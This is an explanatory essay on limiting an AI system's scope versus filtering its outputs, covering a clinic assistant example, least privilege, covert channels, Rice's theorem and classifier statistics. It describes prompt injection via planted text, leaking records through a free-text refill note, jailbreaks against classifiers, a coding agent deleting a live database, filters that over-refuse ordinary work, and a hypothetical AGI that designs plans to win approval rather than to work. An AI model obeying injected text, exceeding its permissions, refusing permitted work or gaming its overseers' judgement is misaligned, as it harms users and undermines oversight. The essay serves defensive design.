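# Limiting what an AI system may know and do, compared with filtering its individual outputs

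## What does it mean to limit a system's scope instead of its outputs?

Organisations that use AI systems have two broad ways to keep them from doing harm. They can decide in advance which subjects a system may deal with and which actions it may take, and build it to stay within those limits. Or they can leave its scope broad and check each answer or action, blocking any that breaks a rule. Most systems combine the two. The choice predates modern AI. In the 1960s, computer security engineers were already weighing lists of what to allow against lists of what to forbid.

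Suppose a clinic's website offers patients an assistant that answers questions about medicines, reads the signed-in patient's record, books appointments and requests prescription refills. The assistant runs on a general language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues, and that answers questions by continuing them. The model is not specific to medicine and can also draft a tenancy agreement, because the text it learned from included many of them.

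A language model on its own only produces text. To book an appointment, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and supplies values such as the doctor and date. Ordinary software then runs the function. A system that makes a series of these calls to reach a goal, with some freedom to choose the steps, is called an agent. The term has no settled definition, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, acknowledges, but agents commonly plan and act independently over several steps.

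Agents are vulnerable to an attack called prompt injection. The model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so an attacker who plants a sentence in a web page or a referral letter may get the model to follow it as an instruction. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested this on an agent whose job was to try out other companies' chatbots. They considered an attacker who hides instructions in a chatbot's replies, and in some instances the agent visited arbitrary web addresses when instructed to.

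The clinic sets the assistant's scope boundary before the first patient signs in. The assistant deals only with medicines and the clinic's own services, and it can read only the patient's own record. It can request refills of drugs on a list but cannot start a new prescription. An output constraint applies later, to each answer or action the assistant proposes. For example, when the assistant drafts an answer about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a checker looks for a dangerous dose or advice against calling a doctor, then blocks the draft or lets it through. The checker can do the same with a proposed refill.

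Utah is running something close to this in a pilot that began in December 2025, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), 190 common drugs were eligible at the start, while painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs were excluded. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system handles renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days and may not issue new prescriptions or change a treatment plan. These are all limits on scope. But about three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, which is an output constraint with a human as the checker.

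The practitioner can catch problems that the list of eligible drugs does not rule out. One doctor pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The drug is on the list and the patient has taken it before, so only a check of the patient's current condition would reveal the problem. The state has also removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

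### What a boundary contains

A scope boundary limits a system's knowledge, its actions or both. **Knowledge scope** is the information a system can draw on, whether the model learned it in training or receives it during use through documents, search and other tools. The information supplied during use can be narrow, as it is for a payroll agent in one of IMDA's case studies. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps salaries, identity numbers and bank details inside a sealed hardware environment, and the agent receives only meaningless reference codes and flags. An attacker who took over the agent's conversation would find no salaries in it. However, this design doesn't change what the model learned in training, which is a great deal for a general model.

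**Action space** is the set of actions a system can carry out. It depends on the system's tools and the permissions attached to each one. Permission to change the clinic's calendar allows more than permission to read it, and a refill tool that accepts any drug name allows more than one that accepts only 190 listed drugs. IMDA distinguishes action space from autonomy, the degree to which an agent decides how to proceed. An agent that follows a fixed checklist may have the same permissions as one that plans its own steps. Some agents have no predefined list of actions. A "computer use" agent, for example, operates a screen, mouse and browser, so it can do nearly anything a person could do at that computer.

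An **output constraint** checks each answer or proposed action individually and either allows or blocks it. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the usual sequence for agents. The agent generates an action, a separate module checks it against rules (text patterns, keyword blocklists, or a classifier trained to detect violations), and the module blocks the action if it breaks one.

Rules of either sort need a default for cases that nobody foresaw. **Default deny** forbids everything the rule does not list as allowed, while **default permit** allows everything it does not list as forbidden. Both come from conventional security. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, an online copy of US government requirements, uses "deny-by-exception" for a list of software that may not run and "deny-all, permit-by-exception" for a list of software that may, and it rates the second as the stronger policy.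 A default-deny rule for an agent can be simple. If the job is to take customer data from one database and update Salesforce with it, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends a network connection that reaches only those two sites, so that the agent cannot follow an injected instruction to send the data elsewhere.

Agent systems vary a good deal in how they limit scope. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 16 let people configure what the agent can access. Aider, a coding agent, starts without a sandbox (a closed computing environment), while OpenAI's Codex starts in a container without network access. Wang and colleagues trace every public incident in their survey to systems that were open by default, including the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding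 agent in July 2025. This suggests that open defaults are riskier, but a count of public incidents doesn't show how often each kind of system fails, and open systems may have more incidents because they are used more.

### What the rule describes, and where it applies

People who compare scope limits with filters often confuse what a rule describes with where it is applied (its enforcement point). A rule can describe a permitted domain or a list of harms. The enforcement point can be the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), the documents the system receives, its tool permissions or its finished output. These choices are independent, so the clinic could use any combination.

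| Enforcement point | Rule describes a permitted domain (default deny) | Rule lists harms (default permit) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or model weights | The developer trains the model on everyday language and approved medical texts only | The developer removes texts on making poisons |
| Supplied documents | Search returns the patient's own record and the clinic's leaflets | Search covers the whole web except a blocklist of quack-remedy sites |
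| Tool permissions | The assistant can call three tools, and the refill tool accepts listed drugs only | The assistant can call anything in the clinic's software except "delete record" |
| Finished output | A checker passes only answers about medicines or the clinic's services | A checker blocks answers that contain an excessive dose or another patient's name |

The two approaches overlap in the bottom row. A checker that passes only answers about medicines examines one finished answer at a time, like any other output constraint, but it enforces a scope that the clinic set before use. Such products are common. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, lists filters that hold a model's text to set patterns, make it select among predefined options or block whole topics. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE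 Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes "scope gating", which rejects or reroutes requests outside the deployment's subject matter. Developers can build the gate using only examples from within that subject matter, without listing everything a user might wrongly ask. The paper recommends using it alongside policy filters, with human review for high-stakes actions.

One program can use both types of rule. In *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that operates a personal computer, a language model drafts a plan and a short function checks it before anything runs. The function rejects any plan that uses a tool outside a list of eleven, or in which the user's words or the text passed to a tool match one of roughly thirty forbidden patterns, such as the command that wipes a disk or the word "password". The tool list therefore blocks even tools that nobody anticipated, while the patterns miss a destructive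 command if nobody anticipated its wording. The patterns would presumably also block a harmless request for a reminder to change a password.

A common criticism of filters is that they must anticipate and enumerate every possible violation, which is why *Auton* calls checking after generation "inherently fragile". The criticism is fair for lists of harms, but it doesn't apply to every check made after generation. The part of *AnovaX* that compares tools with a list of eleven also runs after generation, and it enumerates no violations. *Auton*'s remedy is to give unsafe actions zero probability while the model is still generating. Somebody still has to define the safe set first, and the quality of that definition matters at least as much as when the software checks it.

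Nor does a designer have to pick one enforcement point. *KAIJU* (2026), a system for running agents, applies the same list of allowed tools repeatedly. The planning model sees only the tools on the list. If the name of some other tool turns up anyway, through the model's error or an injection, a scheduler rejects it. A tool on the list can also carry a cap on its impact, so that a command line with a cap of 1 runs diagnostics and refuses to delete anything. A call to tool *t* with parameters *p* on behalf of user *u* goes ahead only if it passes three tests:

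*t* ∈ *S*, *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*), and *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

Here *S* is the list of tools and *I* is the impact of the call. The impact must stay under the lower of two ceilings, *σ* for the declared intent and *c* for the particular tool. *C* is the reply of a separate clearance service, which the software consults last because it is the slowest. None of these checks uses a language model. In the clinic, the refill tool would be in *S*, and a routine refill would fall under the ceilings but a doubled dose would not. The clearance service could then base its reply on the particular patient and day, so the last step of a scope check may well be a case-by-case judgement.

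### Unable, forbidden and disinclined

"The assistant doesn't prescribe opioids" can mean three things. The assistant may be unable to prescribe them because the clinic never connected it to a prescribing function. It may be connected to the function but lack permission to use it, so the pharmacy software rejects the call. Or the call may work, but training or an instruction has made the model unlikely to make it.

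A patient can't tell these limits apart until something goes wrong. An injected sentence directly influences what the model is inclined to do, but it has no effect on a missing function and can get past a permission check only if the check has a flaw. For this reason, IMDA advises organisations to block a tool with access controls instead of telling the model not to use it, and to add monitoring or human review wherever they have to rely on a weaker control.

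Many products rely on a weaker kind of limit, instructions that the model may or may not follow. Of the 14 production systems with written policies in Wang and colleagues' survey, 5 had a layer of this kind. Wang and colleagues regard this as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That is about right against an attacker, but it seems too harsh for everyday use, where most problems come from ordinary confusion and a clear instruction helps.

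Fixed permissions suit rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as which drugs and whose record the system may deal with. They cannot express a rule like "Don't frighten a patient who has just had a bad diagnosis." IMDA accepts that where fixed rules cannot easily define the risk, as with harmful content, safeguards that use a model can be the most effective.

Whether an AI is unable to do something also depends on the whole system, including its tools. An assistant without an email function cannot send email, but if it has a web browser, it can still leak a record through a contact form. A model that never learned a fact can look it up if it has a search engine.

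### Directing, limiting and opposing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a related distinction for much more powerful systems. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three approaches to an AGI, an AI with general abilities. Direction means that the AI wants to do the right thing in some domain. Limitation means that it does not think or act in domains where its makers have not yet aligned its aims with theirs. Opposition means that people try to stop it from succeeding at the wrong thing, assuming it would do the wrong thing if it had the power.

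If an AI suddenly gets internet access, a well-directed one uses the connection to do good, while a limited one does nothing with it because its programmers have not "whitelisted" the internet as a domain it may think about. Opposition would mean trying to prevent the connection by keeping the machine off every network, and then putting its processors in a metal cage in case it finds a way to send phone signals by manipulating its own memory.

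Yudkowsky thinks designers should rely on direction and limitation, and add opposition only as a fallback. He pictures an agent as a search for actions that achieve something. If the search is looking for ways to hurt people, it was a mistake to run it, and a barrier that stops it from finding any is a poor second best. He therefore advises designing the AI as though it will get internet access "on some random Tuesday", and asking what it would do then.

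By this classification, much of what engineers call limiting scope is opposition. If the clinic's model tries to call a tool outside its list of three, the list makes the call fail. Limitation in Yudkowsky's sense is a property of the AI itself, and would remain if the list were removed. Suppose a technician gives the clinic assistant web access by mistake. If the assistant carries on booking appointments, it had some limitation of its own, but if it starts browsing, only the tool list was keeping it off the web.

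How much this matters depends on the system being limited. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that could find holes its makers had not imagined, and a list of permitted tools may not contain such an AI for long. The clinic is more likely to face a confused model or a malicious sentence in a referral letter, and limits that apply regardless of the model's intentions help a great deal with both.

### Origins in computer security

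The idea of constraining a program from outside dates back at least to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), in which Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Lampson treated confinement as a constraint that can be imposed on any program while it runs, rather than a property of the program, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's limitation. Confinement guarantees only that the program will not leak the data, and a program that works when unconfined may fail when confined.

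The simplest rule that achieves this is total isolation: the confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this impractical, and most of the note covers what happens when a designer relaxes the rule. The program can leave data in a file for its owner to collect. It can encode data in the bill it sends for its services, which is a legitimate channel. It can also vary its use of the machine in a pattern that another program can detect from the system's performance. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

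Like the bill, the clinic assistant's refill requests can leak information. A request may include a free-text note to the pharmacist, and an injected instruction could make the assistant put parts of the patient's record in it. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into such a channel, so the clinic might replace the free text with a menu of fixed phrases. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson also suggested the easier option of capping how much information a channel can carry.

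Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Discussions of agents most often cite least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job needs. In the paper's example, an airline lets reservation clerks make and cancel bookings, and lets boarding staff do the same and also print the passenger list for their own flights. Restricting permissions this way is meant to contain accidents and to shorten the list of suspects when someone misuses a permission. Another principle, that the system must check every access to every object, underlies the reference monitors that now stand between some agents and their tools.

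"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits E. Glaser in 1965 with the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to deny anything that isn't explicitly permitted. In a large system, designers will overlook something whichever kind of list they write, but they are more likely to find out about an omission from a list of what's permitted. If a clinic leaves a common blood-pressure drug off its AI assistant's list of permitted refills, the assistant refuses the refill and patients soon call. If the clinic instead keeps a list of forbidden drugs and leaves one off, the refills go out as normal and nobody has a reason to call.

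## Why might a boundary be safer than judging each output?

Glaser's principle is about which mistakes a designer will notice. Supporters of scope boundaries also make four broader arguments: permitted things are easier to list than harmful ones, a checker's small errors add up over many actions, no procedure can recognise harmful behaviour in every case, and removing a hazard is better than guarding against it. Each argument faces a serious objection, and output constraints also have advantages.

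### Listing what is allowed

The people who set up a system for a narrow job know what the job needs. The clinic's assistant needs a handful of functions and a list of refillable drugs, which a pharmacist can check drug by drug. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a conversation about medicines, because that depends on what patients will ask, what attackers will think of and what doctors have yet to learn about the drugs. If a list of what is permitted is easier to complete than a list of what might go wrong, a rule based on the permitted list will have fewer gaps.

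Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published a description of its cybersecurity filters that shows how hard it is to list harms. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign ("dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders). The prohibited category includes ransomware and the sabotage of power and water systems, and Anthropic says it may add or remove items over time. Security staff regularly do some of the prohibited things for good reasons. The high-risk category includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its own systems. That work is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission, and the request alone often doesn't give a filter enough information to distinguish the two.

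But Anthropic's list of benign uses is just as open-ended. It includes debugging, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works, while debugging malware is on the prohibited list. A general programming assistant needs such fine distinctions whether its rule lists permitted tasks or forbidden ones, because many tasks on the two lists are the same work done by different people. So the argument holds for narrow jobs and weakens as the job broadens. Software can check whether a refill request is for one of 190 listed drugs, but anyone listing the programming tasks an assistant may help with will end up describing harms in order to exclude them.

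### Small errors over many actions

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still fail if it makes enough decisions. Let *e* be the chance that, on any one action, the system proposes something harmful and the checker misses it. The chance that the action goes well is 1 − *e*. If the actions are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that *n* actions all go well is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

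*P*(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 actions, 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. The same formula gives these figures for other rates:

| Error rate per action | 100 actions | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
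| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at the company Mashin, uses this calculation to argue against monitoring. McCann imagines a monitor that covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can affect the world. After 100 actions, there is a 63% chance that at least one has taken an uncovered route, and after 1,000 the chance is 99.996%. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task. The error rate is zero for a function that the clinic never connected, so the formula gives zero however many actions the assistant takes.

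McCann's figures count actions that escape the monitor, most of which may be harmless. The chance of harm also depends on how often the model proposes something harmful. If one in 1,000 of the clinic assistant's proposals is harmful and the checker misses one in ten of those, *e* is 1 in 10,000. Either a better-behaved model or a better checker would lower *e*.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a checker's errors tend to come from the same blind spots. Suppose 100 clinics each run the assistant for 10,000 actions, and the checker fails 100 times in total. If the failures were independent, about 63 of the clinics would see at least one. But all 100 could happen at a single clinic whose pharmacy software writes doses in a format that the checker misreads. The average error rate would be the same, but the other 99 clinics would have no failures. Without assuming independence,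 the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how errors accumulate but is a poor forecast for any particular system. Dependence can also make matters worse, since an attacker who finds one gap can use it repeatedly.

A more serious objection is that a wrongly written boundary fails every time. The zero in the formula is the chance of breaking the rule, not the chance of doing harm. A system that relied on Utah's drug list alone would renew blood thinners for every patient who had since developed a stomach ulcer. A boundary has its own *e*, the share of permitted actions that turn out to be harmful, and this adds up in the same way. McCann accepts that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. But people can usually trace a repeated mistake, and correcting the list once corrects every later case.

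### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann's main argument against filters comes from the theory of computation. McCann argues that agents run on, and often write, programs in general-purpose languages, and that no procedure can decide for every such program whether it complies with a policy, because compliance depends on what the program does. McCann concludes that governing an agent's actions by analysing its behaviour will always leave gaps, however good the tools become.

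The last premise is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always correctly determine whether it has such a property. In symbols, if φᵢ is the function that the *i*-th program computes and *Q* is the property, the set {*i* : φᵢ has *Q*} is undecidable.

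The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any program would ever send a patient's record outside the clinic. Take any program *P* that sends nothing itself, and write a new program that first runs *P* and then sends the record. The new program sends the record only if *P* stops. The procedure would therefore determine whether *P* stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

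McCann's remedy is to separate computing from acting. The agent's program can run any computation, but it can affect the outside world only by sending a structured request to a single gateway, which checks that the request carries the necessary permission before performing the action. The gateway doesn't need to predict what the program will do next, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The checks have a negligible effect on speed. In McCann's measurements, a typical operation took 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without. A companion paper contains 454 computer-checked theorems about the design, including a proof that every action a program can express passes through the gateway.

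Those theorems establish that the gateway is complete, but not that filters must fail. The step from Rice's theorem to that conclusion is weak, because the theorem concerns predicting everything a program would do on every possible input. A filter has the much easier task of judging one finished answer or one proposed action. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a refill request names a drug outside the list. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a very large table could in principle record the right verdict for each. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, though someone would still have to know the right verdicts, which is a separate difficulty.

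McCann concedes that content filters "sidestep" the theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but argues that no finite set of rules will cover every violation, because nobody can formally specify what counts as harmful or private in ordinary language. This is a good point, but it is not a theorem, and it also applies to boundaries that describe subjects, since "questions about medicines" is no easier to define formally than "dangerous medical advice".

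The theorem also rules out only a procedure that never makes a mistake in either direction. A filter can still err on the safe side by blocking everything it does not recognise as harmless. Many programming languages have worked this way for decades, rejecting some sound programs because their automatic checks cannot confirm that they are sound. Whether users will tolerate such false rejections needs to be tested by experiment. A boundary also causes false rejections, since limiting refills to a list of 190 drugs blocks many harmless refills of other drugs.

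The argument applies most strongly to checkers that read code before an agent runs it. Suppose a coding agent writes a long script, and a checker must decide whether the script could ever delete the company's database. Rice showed that no general method can answer this kind of question. If the script runs in a sandbox with no connection to the database, the checker doesn't need to answer it. McCann's gateway has a similar advantage, even though it judges proposed actions one at a time, as an output constraint does. It is reliable because its rule checks only the form of a request and no action can bypass the gateway.

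### Filters with limited resources

A result from July 2026 deals with filters directly. Every response a language model might give has some probability, and training the model to behave well usually makes harmful responses less likely without making them impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, asked whether a filter with limited resources could remove what is left. Their main proposition has three assumptions:

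1. Safety training never reduces a response's probability to exactly zero. If the original model could give response *y* to prompt *x*, so can the trained one.
2. For some of the prompts that users send, the trained model has a non-zero chance of giving a harmful response.
3. For each prompt, the filter can query the model at most *q* times, for instance by drawing sample responses or asking how probable they are, before it selects an output.

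According to the proposition, for every limit *q* on the number of queries, there is a rate *c* greater than zero such that every filter within the limit lets harmful responses through at a rate of at least *c*. More queries may lower the rate, but no fixed number brings it to zero.

Two supporting theorems show how hard filtering can be. The first assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, then for some models, no efficient filter that sees only the model's inputs and outputs can come arbitrarily close to an ideal filter, which removes every harmful response and nothing else. The second theorem covers filters that learn about the model only through statistical summaries. In the worst case, the harmful share that remains falls no faster than *d*/*m*,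 where *m* is the number of queries and *d* measures how complex the set of harmful responses is.

These theorems show that hard cases exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. The proposition does not give the size of *c*, so a rate of one in a billion would satisfy it. It also holds only if the filter must release something the model produced. Most commercial filters can return a fixed refusal instead, so they can bring the harmful rate to zero, if necessary by refusing everything. As with Rice's theorem, the mathematics rules out only perfect safety with no loss of usefulness.

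Dutt and colleagues also measured how simple filters perform on prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. One filter sampled several responses, scored each for risky keywords and released the one with the lowest score. For a small Llama model, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. They interpret this as a plateau above zero. However, both rates were still falling between 16 and 64 samples, though more slowly, so it is unclear whether there is a floor. The study also labeled harm by keywords, without human judges, and a keyword filter is a poor stand-in for a classifier that a company has trained for the purpose.

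The proposition is perhaps more useful for showing how to avoid the problem. If a model cannot produce a harmful response, the first two assumptions no longer hold for that response and there is nothing to filter. Dutt and colleagues suggest changing what a model can represent, which would limit what it can know.

### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. In the usual version, eliminating the hazard is best, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, putting a physical barrier or automatic device between it and people, giving people rules and training, and finally giving them protective equipment. A factory that stops using a toxic solvent doesn't need ventilation, warning signs or masks for it. Measures near the top are more reliable because they don't depend on a device working, or a person remembering,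 every time.

The argument for preferring a boundary is that any ability an AI system doesn't need is a hazard, and a boundary removes that ability while a filter only guards against its use. The term "guardrail" fits this argument because a road needs a guardrail only where a hazard remains, such as a steep drop. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced a study of AI guardrails, suggested that the concept might be too simple and looked to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

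AI companies mostly use several layers of guards. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the common arrangement, which screens user input, routes risky requests to special modes, monitors the model's output and is repeatedly tested with simulated attacks. The evidence that this arrangement is safe comes mainly from those tests, and the guards "rarely guarantee safety". McCann adds that each extra layer tends to cost more and catch less than the one before, but thinks the result can still be safe enough for many uses.

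Ranking elimination first is a problem because the hazard and the benefit are often the same thing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that knew nothing about dangerous germs or toxins couldn't help with either. The hierarchy allows for this, since engineers remove a hazard only where they can do the job without it.

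Not all scope limits count as elimination in the hierarchy of controls. Leaving out the prescribing function does, but a permission check is an automatic barrier and ranks alongside a good output filter. An instruction to the model is a rule, like a sign on a factory wall, and ranks below both. The hierarchy therefore supports boundaries that remove an ability, but gives no reason to prefer a boundary that exists only as an instruction.

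### The advantages of judging outputs

An output constraint can distinguish between cases within a subject, such as by allowing a normal dose of ibuprofen and blocking a dangerous one. It can also consider circumstances such as the patient's age or an earlier message about stomach pain. To do this in advance, a boundary would need an entry for every combination of dose and circumstances.

Output constraints also let a company offer one general model to people with different needs. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and classifiers (smaller AI systems trained to recognise particular content) checked its conversations for dangerous requests and answers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5,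 the system usually passes it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing, which in the safety engineers' terms is a substitution triggered by an output constraint.

A company can change a filter quickly when someone finds a way around it. Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that they would be more likely to catch dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than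 for any earlier release.

Its biology filter moved in the opposite direction. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Questions about lab results and symptoms then mostly went through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The original filter was in effect a boundary around a whole subject. Anthropic used this crude limit until it could better judge individual requests, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

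This speed is an advantage over limits in the training data or the model's weights, which usually take much longer to change, but not over tool permissions. The clinic can take a drug off its refill list in a minute.

### How well output classifiers perform

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers learn from example conversations that an AI system generates from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. They guard mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and required 23.7% more computing.

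*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved on this. Anthropic first had one classifier read the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless without its context. This worked better but used 50% more computing than the older system. It then added a second classifier that needs less computing, reads everything, and passes only suspicious conversations to the first. Since the second classifier never refuses anything itself, it can flag more conversations than necessary.

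In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a harmfulness score from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined its own score with the probe's, giving the two nearly equal weight.

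Testers then tried to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
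|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. According to Anthropic, the final version uses roughly 1% as much computing as running the model itself, compared with 23.7% for the original. How much refusals fell depends on the comparison. The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the first published version's 0.38%, but the older system in these tests refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

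The evidence on security is encouraging but less conclusive than the precise figures suggest. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The paid testers also found no such attack on the two-stage design without the probe, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Some attacks that evade the classifiers also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

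A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. By the compounding formula, someone who sends 1,000 requests has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal. That figure applies only if refusals are spread evenly across users, and they aren't. Most users never ask about anything close to weapons, so a low average is compatible with a much higher false rejection rate for chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

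These figures come from filters that look for a short list of catastrophic harms. False rejections are more common when the list covers a whole field of ordinary work, as with Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. VKTR reported that at launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is far more often than one request in 2,000, although a session can contain many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

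The successor models allow a direct comparison, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share the same weights. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noticed that in Anthropic's results Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. The classifiers had kept those attackers away from the stronger model but sent them to one that was easier to break.

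## Would an AI that knows less be safer?

A model can't reveal what it never learned, and the obvious things to leave out are dangerous facts, such as how to make a nerve agent. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant considered leaving out much more, and wanted more research on AI that knows little or nothing about people. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit.

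Leaving a weapon recipe out of an AI's knowledge protects against users who would misuse it. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about the system itself, in particular a future AGI whose makers had got its aims slightly wrong. Most plans for making an AGI safe have it learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call the result a human model, a term they use for anything in a system that predicts or imitates people.

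### The case against modelling people

Their main example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the AGI is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, first on data for an invented city and then on more unusual data. Its plans look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The city then has to decide whether to build one of them.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a transit plan more if the system that produced it had no model of humans. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good is probably good. If it also knows what people approve of, it can produce a plan that appeals to the engineers but works badly, and such plans may be easier to find than good ones. The engineers can check the plan only with their own judgement, and the better the system predicts that judgement, the weaker their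 approval is as evidence that the plan works.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a sense of how much this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that the system's plan is good, *a* the chance that a good plan looks good to the engineers, and *b* the chance that a bad plan does. Then

*P*(good, given that it looks good) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

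Suppose half the plans are good, and 90% of the good ones look good. If only 10% of the bad ones look good, a good-looking plan has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of people raises that 10% to 80%, the chance falls to 53%, and the engineers' approval is almost no evidence that a plan is good.

But knowledge of people could also raise *p*. A transit planner needs to know when people travel and how far they will walk to a station. In this example, *p* would have to rise from 50% to about 89% to make up for the loss. So the argument depends on whether knowing about people improves the quality of the plans more than their appearance. The argument is more convincing for a task like designing a microchip, where understanding people better would hardly improve the design. It matters less if the engineers have a test that doesn't rely on their judgement.

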